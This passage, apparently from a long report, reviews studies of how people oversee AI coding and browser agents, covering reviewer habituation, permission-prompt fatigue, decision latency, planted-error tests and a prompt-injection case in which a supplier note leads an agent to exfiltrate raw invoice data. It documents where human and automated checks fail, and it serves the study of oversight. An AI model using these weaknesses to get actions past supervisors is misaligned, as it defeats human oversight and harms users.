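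Yu and colleagues separated the effect of reviewers' experience from that of the calendar date. Approval rose with the number of agents' pull requests a person had reviewed, but hardly at all with the date. All four agents received updates during 2025, and if those updates had caused the increase, the date should have mattered more. Trust could still be justified, because a team may learn with experience to give an agent better instructions, which would improve the code its reviewers see.

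The main argument for habituation is based on how many comments reviewers wrote. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote an average of 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate was stable wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as thoroughly.

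But the number of comments doesn't measure how carefully reviewers read the code. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to change, so better code would bring more approvals and fewer comments even if they read every line as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues also count reviews rather than pull requests, and a pull request can get several reviews. Suppose a reviewer used to submit two reviews with comments before approving each pull request, and now submits only one. The approval rate rises from one review in three to one in two, although the reviewer approves every pull request in both periods. If each review with comments contains an average of 1.5, the number of comments per review falls from 1 to 0.75.

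Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not measure the quality of the code. If the share of pull requests that deserved approval rose from 30% to 37%, the approval rate of a reviewer who never made a mistake would rise by the same amount. Researchers could test this explanation by tracking how much approved code later needed repair or removal. If that share grew as reviewers approved more, habituation would be a much stronger explanation; if not, the reviewers probably had good reason to approve more.

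*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a September follow-up, examined whether the language of the comments had also deteriorated, using 10,104 comments from the same group of reviewers. It measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the word choice was, how often comments mentioned specific pieces of code, and how often they asked a question or called for a change. None of the four measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience, and comments averaged about 17 or 18 words throughout.

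Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but those comments were about as detailed as before. This doesn't fit well with the idea that reviewers put less and less effort into everything they write. Habituation is still possible, since a habituated reviewer may miss a problem and write nothing about it.

Yu, Liu and Zhang found that changes in the approval rate helped to predict later changes in how often comments mentioned specific code. The language measures were of little use in predicting approvals, although they had expected that a change in language might give early warning of a rise in approvals.

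They did find a change when they used a language model to represent the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would produce, but reviewers changed in different directions. A classifier that used these differences to tell later comments from earlier ones scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for labelling every comment "later". The changes may also reflect what people were reviewing, since someone who moves from a project's tests to its payment system will write about different things.

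### Why practitioners click through

After the 18 interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about how they handle permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People could choose more than one answer, and they may have been reluctant to admit to carelessness.

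Their reasons resemble the explanations that Yu and colleagues considered for reviewers. Some described habituation. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that after a while "I stopped caring". Others cited workload. One often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Trust also played a part. Of those surveyed, 31.8% said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

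Some interviewees had a better reason to pay less attention. They ran the agent in an isolated environment, where it could do little damage. Approving quickly may be sensible in that setting, but it would be reckless on a company's main database.

People also say they check risky requests more carefully. In the survey, 76.6% said they did this for requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% for requests they had not expected. If they do, a supervisor could approve hundreds of requests to read files with little thought, study the few deletion requests closely, and still have an approval rate of 97%. The approval rate for deletions alone would then be more informative than the overall rate. But the survey records what people believe they do, and a person who has stopped reading prompts may not notice that one is a deletion request.

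Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Some systems learn from a user's past decisions which requests to allow automatically. If the user approved those requests because they were tired or in a hurry, the system would make those approvals a permanent rule.

### Stepping in while an agent browses the web

Supervisors of agents that operate a web browser can easily do part of the job themselves, so takeovers are common enough to study. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people each completing 20 tasks with such an agent. Half of the tasks were the same for everyone (for example, finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000), and participants chose the rest. They could pause the agent, carry out steps themselves and hand control back. The resulting 400 runs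 are called CowCorpus.

Guo and colleagues describe each person's interventions with four measures. Suppose a run has ten steps and the person does steps 4, 5, 9 and 10.

| Measure | How it works | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Periods of human control, divided by all steps | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Intensity | Human steps, divided by agent steps | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Position | Average place of the human steps in the run, where 1 is the end | 0.7 |
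| Handback rate | Share of periods of human control after which the agent resumes | 1/2 = 0.5 |

On average, people took 1.6 of the 8.7 steps (18%) in the standard tasks and 0.9 of the 7 steps (13%) in the tasks they chose themselves. The same paper reports totals of 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, which would mean that people took 35% of all steps. That is hard to reconcile with the averages.

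Guo and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 20 people into four groups with similar measures.

| Style | How often they step in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | The agent finishes the task |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier in the task | They nearly always hand control back |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | They sometimes hand control back |
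| Takeover | Rarely | Late | They usually finish the task themselves |

A simple intervention rate would be similar for the hands-off and takeover groups, even though people in the takeover group do the last part of the work themselves. With only 20 people, each group is small, and the researchers chose the number of groups in advance. The styles therefore describe these participants better than they estimate how common each style is.

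Participants stepped in for three main reasons. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake or become stuck, for instance by choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for a product. Sometimes it had missed a preference, which the user might not have mentioned. Someone who asked it to buy toothpaste might name a brand only after seeing what it was about to choose. And sometimes the website was too difficult for the agent, as when it faced a captcha, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. Helping with a captcha counts as an intervention but does not show whether the supervisor would notice an error.

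Guo and colleagues also trained language models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene, based on the agent's earlier steps, the current web page and the proposed action. Users intervened at about 15% of the 251 test steps, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would be right 85.3% of the time. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3%, which is no better than that program. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4% is the difference between the model's accuracy before and after training.

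Unlike that program, the trained model identified some interventions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of actual interventions it predicted with the share of its predictions that were correct, was 0.30. Predicting an intervention at every step would score 0.26. Three commercial models from 2024 and 2025, without special training, scored between 0.20 and 0.29. All four models therefore still had difficulty predicting when a particular person would step in.

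The researchers still built the predictions into a browser agent that asked for help only when it expected the user to intervene. Sixteen people tried it, and their average rating was 36.8% higher than the earlier version's. Only four of them had used both versions, and the ratings covered qualities such as effort, control and speed, not how many errors people caught.

An agent that uses past interventions to learn when to ask can also learn to overlook the errors its users missed. If people didn't notice an error, the training data labels that step as one where the agent should continue. Even an agent that predicted interventions perfectly would then not ask about the same errors, leaving people to miss them again.

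In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how people and agents divided the work and how closely people stayed involved. The strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than whether they corrected those actions once they were visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at intervening when one occurred.

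Better supervision can come with fewer interventions. Suppose an agent takes 40 problematic actions in 100 tasks without a plan, and the supervisor corrects half of them. With a plan, the agent takes 20, and the supervisor again corrects half. Interventions fall from 20 to 10, which could look like neglect, but uncorrected actions also fall from 20 to 10.

Participants' accounts also suggested why more control did not necessarily help them. Whether they intervened depended partly on the controls they had, but also on whether they could recognise, while the agent was working, that a risky moment needed their judgement. Chen and colleagues conclude that effective oversight depends on alerting people to such moments early enough to act, rather than on involving them as much as possible.

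## How long decisions take and what the time reveals

An alert helps only if the supervisor can still act on it, so response time matters for safety. A very short decision time can also show that someone didn't review the work carefully, since nobody can read a long code change in two seconds. A long time is weaker evidence of care, because a recorded time usually covers several activities and may include very little thought.

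### The parts of decision latency

Decision latency, the time from prompt to answer, has five parts.

| Part | What the supervisor is doing | What could mark its end |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting unread | Working elsewhere, with the prompt out of sight | The prompt's window comes to the front |
| Noticing | Facing the right screen without having registered the prompt | An eye tracker, or the first click or scroll |
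| Reading | Going through the request and the files behind it | No reliable sign |
| Deciding | Weighing whether to allow the action | The first keystroke or mouse movement of the answer |
| Acting | Clicking a button, or typing a refusal and new instructions | The recorded decision |

A basic log records only when a decision starts and ends, so it can't show how the time was divided. Software that also records which window is in front can separate waiting time from the rest. No log separates reading from deciding, because people form a view as they read and return to the text when they are unsure.

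The recorded latency of an approval can be mostly time the prompt spent waiting before the supervisor looked at it. Suppose five agents stop at approval prompts at the same moment, and the supervisor comes back ten minutes later and answers one prompt every six seconds. The recorded latencies range from 606 to 630 seconds, although the supervisor spent only 30 seconds on all five prompts. The time between consecutive answers better indicates how much attention a prompt received, unless the supervisor read several prompts before answering any.

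Researchers who study automated cars can divide response time into more parts because they have cameras and sensors. When a car signals its driver to take over, they can time when the driver looks up, looks at the road, touches the wheel and first steers or brakes. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and process the signal.

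The parts also have different causes. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers' immediate reactions, such as looking back at the road, depended mainly on how aware they were of the situation. Drivers with less spare mental capacity took longer to begin deliberately controlling the car, and awareness explained little of the remaining difference. Making an approval prompt louder or brighter might therefore help a supervisor notice it sooner, but would do little for one who is too busy to think about it.

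### From the agent's error to the supervisor's response

Detection delay is the time from the agent's error to the supervisor's response. It can be far longer than decision latency. For example, a supervisor might approve a faulty edit after four seconds and discover the fault a week later. Measuring detection delay requires knowing when the error happened, which the log does not record.

An average delay can also mislead because it leaves out errors that nobody catches. Suppose two supervisors each face ten errors in an hour. One catches six of them, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 minutes, and misses the rest. The other catches the same six just as quickly and the remaining four after 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes. The average delay is 2 minutes for the first supervisor and 11.2 minutes for the second, although the second did better. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in driving research,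 where average takeover times leave out participants who never reacted.

A fairer measure is the share of all errors a supervisor catches within a given time. Both supervisors caught 60% within three minutes, but only the second reached 100% within the hour. If sessions end at different times, researchers can estimate this share with the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which counts each case for as long as someone was observing it.

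How much a delay costs depends on whether the supervisor can undo the error:

- If they can, the loss grows gradually, roughly in proportion to the delay, as the agent builds more work on the mistake.
- If they can't, the loss is complete once the action takes effect. A response before that moment prevents all of it, and a response afterwards can only prevent a repeat.

If the agent's command to delete branches on a shared server removes 100 of them at one per second, a supervisor who interrupts after 15 seconds saves 85, while one who takes a minute saves 40. If the server deletes them all at once and has no backup, neither supervisor saves any, and only a check before the command runs would help.

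When an action becomes permanent after a short time, a supervisor's average response time matters less than how often they respond in time. Suppose an e-mail program waits 5 seconds before sending each message so that the user can cancel it. A supervisor who always responds after 10 seconds stops no bad messages. One who responds after 2 seconds half the time and after 18 seconds otherwise also averages 10 seconds, but stops half of them.

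### Why slow answers can be wrong

People who answer the same question faster tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Evidence-accumulation models explain this by assuming that people take in evidence one piece at a time, and that some pieces point to the wrong answer by chance. People keep a running total and answer when it reaches the threshold for either choice. A higher threshold takes longer to reach, but a few misleading pieces are less likely to decide the answer because chance errors have more time to cancel out.

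This threshold is how much evidence a supervisor wants before giving either answer. It differs from the criterion in signal detection theory, which describes the answer they lean towards.

In the simplest version, the evidence favours the correct answer at an average rate v and the thresholds lie at a distance a on either side of the starting point. If the random variation has a standard size of 1, then

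share of correct answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The table gives results for a hasty supervisor (a = 1) and a careful one (a = 2), if one unit of time is ten seconds. The values of v are invented: 1 for an easy case, 0.25 for a hard case, and 0 for a case in which the supervisor sees nothing that distinguishes a good action from a bad one.

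| Case | Hasty supervisor | Careful supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7.6 seconds, 88% correct | 19.3 seconds, 98% correct |
| Hard | 9.8 seconds, 62% correct | 37.0 seconds, 73% correct |
| No useful evidence | 10 seconds, 50% correct | 40 seconds, 50% correct |

The careful supervisor is slower and more often right on both the easy and the hard cases. But each supervisor is slower and more often wrong on the hard cases. If half of the careful supervisor's cases are easy and half are hard, their correct answers take 27 seconds on average and their wrong ones take 36. An analyst who looked only at this supervisor's times might conclude that taking longer caused the mistakes.

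The bottom row matters most for AI agents. If a prompt leaves out the decisive fact, or the supervisor does not understand the code, a higher threshold only adds time. If the evidence is misleading, waiting for more of it also makes a wrong answer more likely.

Psychologists developed these models mainly for choices that take a second or two, so they apply only loosely to someone reading a prompt for half a minute. The models do have some support outside the laboratory. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites research on real roads in which such models, or a simple threshold for how fast the car ahead appears to grow, described the timing of drivers' braking better than a fixed reaction time did.

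### Four versions of an approval prompt

A supervisor may need to know what an agent did earlier to judge the action it proposes next. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

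Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers decide on requests like this one. Each person used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions (960 in total), six of them about harmful actions. The first interface, a basic prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second gave the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but placed the user's restriction at the top and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

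The last column is a calculation from the pooled approval rates, with refusal as "yes".

| Interface | Median time | Harmful actions approved | Sound actions approved | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 |
| Exact details | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 |
| Full log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 |
| Connected summary | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 |

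With the full log, people took more than twice as long as with the basic prompt and approved far fewer harmful actions. The log also gave them more information, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement. Someone could study the basic prompt for a minute and still not learn where report.csv came from. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to vary the time limit while keeping the information the same.

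People also became more willing to refuse actions. The criterion, calculated from the same rates, fell from 0.75 with the basic prompt to 0.19 with the connected summary. If only the criterion had changed and d' had stayed at 1.26, people would have cut their approvals of harmful actions from 55% to about 33%, but they would have refused about 21% of the sound actions instead of the 14% they actually refused. The summary also helped people tell harmful actions from sound ones, which accounts for the rest of the improvement.

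People decided faster with the connected summary than with the full log, and they approved fewer of the harmful actions (29 of 120, compared with 39 of 120). If the difference in approvals is real, a team that treated falling decision times as a sign of carelessness would have mistaken an improvement for a problem.

However, the difference is uncertain. After adjusting for the task and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the summary reduced approvals of harmful actions by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that the summary saved time is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0. Each interface had only 20 users, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

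The summary did not help people catch harmful actions when the violation depended on a connection across several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such actions whether they saw the log or the summary. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain a connection that runs through several files.

The summaries in the experiment were also correct. In practice, a program has to find the connections, and Hossain and colleagues' program detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. If it missed one, the supervisor would read a reassuring summary and might approve the action faster than they would with a log. The program took a median of 24 milliseconds per check, so a fast check is not necessarily a poor one, at least when software does it.

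At the median times, handling 100 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes with the basic prompt and 55 minutes with the summary. The volunteers had reason to spend that time because half of the requests they saw were harmful. People who rarely see a harmful request may not read a longer prompt as carefully.

### Faster checking that catches no more errors

In a study of a different display, people checked faster but caught no more of the agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. In its controlled experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Each judged four answers with the system's existing display, which lists the agent's steps, and four with a new one. Half of the answers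 in each set were wrong.

The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the steps and screenshots behind them. A green tick marked each requirement the agent reported meeting.

The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages. Arrows run from the existing display to the new one.

| What happened | Cases | Average time | Confidence (1–7) |
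|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, caught | 13 → 13 | 271 → 230 seconds | 3.54 → 4.23 |
| Wrong answer, missed | 11 → 11 | 252 → 234 seconds | 3.64 → 4.82 |
| Right answer, accepted | 22 → 24 | 208 → 211 seconds | 5.05 → 4.71 |
| Right answer, rejected | 2 → 0 | 151 seconds → none | 1.50 → none |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

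With the new display, people caught errors about 41 seconds faster, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. This was the study's largest effect on confidence. The study had few participants, and the evidence for the speed gain is weak because its 95% interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

Decision time was almost no help in telling who had caught an error. With the new display, people took 230 seconds on average when they caught one and 234 seconds when they missed one. Whether or not they caught the error, they took longer than they did over right answers, so a long decision was a better sign that the agent had erred than that the person had noticed. A timer that turned red after five minutes may have hidden larger differences by hurrying the slowest people.

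Many participants checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. The green ticks may also have reassured them. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met also got a tick.

An earlier experiment in the same project compared three other displays, again with 12 people. The participants' times included thinking aloud and writing down their reasons.

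| Display | Average time on wrong answers | Wrong answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 427 seconds | 39% |
| Short text with links to evidence | 294 seconds | 52% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 542 seconds | 65% |

People got the best results with the slowest display, but they did better with the fastest than with the flowchart. Those who missed errors with the flowchart often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. They had spent about seven minutes on each answer, much of it following plausible steps that did not reveal the mistake. Each display had its own set of tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of these results.

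### Speed and safety when drivers take over

Drivers of partly automated cars have to take control when the automation reaches its limits. Researchers have timed these takeovers in far more experiments than they have timed people stepping in on AI agents. Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

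In studies that compared a long time limit with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over with the long limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and adjust their position before they take the wheel. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of care, but it can also be a sign of distraction, since drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer.

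Drivers also took about one second less the second time they had to take over. Supervisors whose approvals become faster over weeks of use may similarly have learned where to look, or they may be reading less.

Drivers can take over quickly but unsafely. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Short takeover times are also most common in emergencies, so across situations, fast responses tend to go with greater danger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should make sure drivers have enough time, and should not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time.

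Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and concluded that takeovers improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but get worse when the time is unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. They do not give a figure for the best amount of time.

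A time limit based on the average takeover time also leaves many drivers without enough time, because some need much longer than average. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a margin. An agent's software could similarly wait longer for an answer to a complicated request, as long as the agent does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected took place in driving simulators, and people may respond differently on real roads. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers. More recently, Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers during ordinary driving, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car.

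In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off, so the recorded handover came after the response had begun. The gap was typically only 0.08 seconds. An agent's log can have the same flaw, because it records when the supervisor pressed the interrupt key, not when they first suspected a problem.

Wang and Zhou also measured how close each car came to a crash by its time to collision, which is how long it would take to hit the car ahead if neither changed speed. In 2,031 cases, the driver's car was still closing in on the car ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

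These drivers had already responded, but braking takes time to remove the difference in speed. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the cases took more than about two seconds to resolve, and a quarter took more than five. Similarly, after interrupting an agent, the supervisor still has to find and repair what the agent changed. A measure of detection delay that stops at the interruption doesn't include this work.

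### A reported 1.2 seconds per insurance claim

Very short decision times are easier to interpret than long ones, because they can rule out that a person read the evidence. A dispute over the American health insurer Cigna illustrates what a short time can establish. The dispute concerns claims-handling software, not an AI agent, but the doctors involved had to accept or reject a machine's proposal, as a supervisor does at an approval prompt.

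Cigna's PxDx process compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis. If the codes match, the software pays the claim. If not, it sends the claim to one of the company's doctors, who can sign a denial. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 denials took only 10 seconds.

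ProPublica does not explain how the 1.2-second figure was calculated. If doctors signed claims in batches, it may be the total time divided by the number of claims, in which case they did not decide each claim separately.

The number of denials provides a rough check that does not rely on measured times. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they could have spent an average of at most 9.5 seconds on each claim. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials would have taken about 40 hours.

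Cigna disputes the account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) defended PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. On a web page about the process, Cigna states that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, and applies only after the patient has received treatment. Cigna also describes the software there as simple matching of codes, without algorithms or AI.

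Patients who sued Cigna do call the system an algorithm, and argue that the doctors rubber-stamped its output. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in May, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and wrote that the doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. By then, the court had dismissed one of the patients' three claims and let the other two proceed. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the trial was due in November 2027.

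Part of the disagreement is about what the doctors needed to read. Nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Someone could perhaps confirm in that time that two codes do not match, but the software has already done so, and repeating the comparison will rarely catch an error in the rule itself.

One denial involved this kind of error. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through Cigna, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he was deficient in vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

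Independent doctors would have to re-examine a random sample of the denied claims, with the patients' files, to find out how many errors Cigna's doctors let through. A single case can't show how often the denials were wrong, and appeals are a poor guide because the company expected only about 5% of people to appeal.

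## Measuring error detection with planted errors

Re-examining past decisions, as independent doctors could do with Cigna's denials, works well only when errors are common, and most of what an AI agent does is sound. If one action in a thousand is harmful, an expert has to re-examine about 100,000 of a supervisor's decisions to find 100 that involved a harmful action. It is much faster for a tester to plant a known error in the work and record whether the supervisor catches it, because the tester already knows the right answer.

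### Designing the test

A company could test whether its developers would refuse an agent's request to delete a customer database by replacing one routine prompt with that request. The request has to resemble one the agent might make at that point. A developer changing the colours of a web page would probably notice a database command because it is out of place, but might still approve the same command while working on a database.

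Planted errors have to appear at unpredictable times, or developers will concentrate when they expect a test and relax afterwards. The software also has to block the planted action even if the developer approves it. This is simple for a command, because the tester can change the text in the approval prompt without changing the real command. It is harder for code, because a planted defect that a reviewer misses becomes a real one unless the tester removes it before anyone uses the program.

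Finally, the test needs sound actions as well as bad ones, so that the tester can count false alarms. An experiment with 55 students shows how misleading the results can be without that count. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted wrong suggestions in a tool that proposes code one line at a time, and the students did not know about them. A student who needed `count++`, which adds one to a counter, might see `count--`, which subtracts one. Students passed a check if they ignored the wrong line, or if they accepted it but immediately changed or deleted it. Otherwise they failed.

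Students who accepted more suggestions by pressing the Tab key tended to fail more of the checks (correlation 0.73). This is largely because a student fails a check by accepting a bad suggestion. Suppose two students accept suggestions without reading them, one accepting 90% and the other 10%. The first would fail about 90% of the checks and the second about 10%, although neither can tell good suggestions from bad ones. To measure that ability, the researchers would also have to count how often each student rejected a good suggestion.

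### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic used a planted command to compare people with its automated check. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If a tester approved it, the software only recorded the approval.

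The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The other figures in this table can be calculated from these.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
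|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the person would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share caught only from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%. People refused about 5% of the commands the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because the commands the check missed also looked less alarming to people.

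Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not state whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If some testers reached 50 prompts because they clicked through faster than others, part of the difference would come from the testers' habits rather than the number of prompts they had seen.

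The published account also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so the decline could have two very different explanations. This table combines Anthropic's detection rates with invented false-alarm rates. The 3% figure comes from the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse.

| Point in the session | Dangerous commands refused | Sound commands refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.93 |
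| Late, if sound refusals stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |
| Late, if sound refusals also fall | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |

If people refuse fewer planted errors but just as many sound actions, their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, has nearly vanished, and clearer prompts might help. If refusals of sound actions also fall, only their criterion, or threshold for refusing, has moved, and they would need a reason to refuse more readily.

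The comparison with the automated check has the same gap. The check clearly doesn't block everything, since developers use it all day, but the published experiment compares only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, not how many safe ones.

The testers may have been less careful than people at work because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew that someone was assessing them. Each tester was given only one planted command, so the study also can't show how detection varies between people. Every tester may have had a 13.6% chance of noticing, or about one in seven may nearly always notice such commands.

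Anthropic designed the comparison, decided which numbers to release, and published the study in the announcement that made automated checking the default, so it had an interest in the result. Apollo Research provided some support for the automated check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo's test did not involve human supervisors, so the 13.6% figure still comes only from Anthropic's study. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but this adds little protection if they review them the way the testers did.

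### Hidden defects in finished code

A dangerous command is visible in the prompt, but people often have to look for defects in code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a silent defect that the automatic tests didn't catch, though participants had to run those tests before submitting. In the remaining two, the code failed the tests and a comment pointed to the problem. The instructions warned all participants that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

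Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not reveal the error, but a participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect.

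| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Worked on code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Few people skipped checking altogether. People missed the most errors at the next stage, when many reran the example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five cases, people saw the evidence but did not understand what it meant, like the AutoCAMS operators who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

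The meaning of "detection rate" also depends on which stage is counted. The study's main figure counts repairs, so it leaves out four people who recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They would have succeeded in a job where the supervisor only has to refuse faulty work.

Participants seldom knew that they had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects that nobody repaired. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people had repaired the defect. Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

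Which defects were planted affected the results at least as much as who took part. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. A researcher who used only tasks like billing would have concluded that people supervise agents well. The overall rate of 39% therefore applies to this set of defects, and another set could easily produce 20% or 60%.

People improved within the session, resolving 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had done. One participant, who had expected to pass all three and failed one, suspected a trap and checked more carefully from then on. About 92% of tasks got some extra checking in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checks. A test can therefore change the behaviour it measures, and the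 first-round figure is probably closer to what an unsuspecting supervisor would achieve.

### Whether longer work finds more defects

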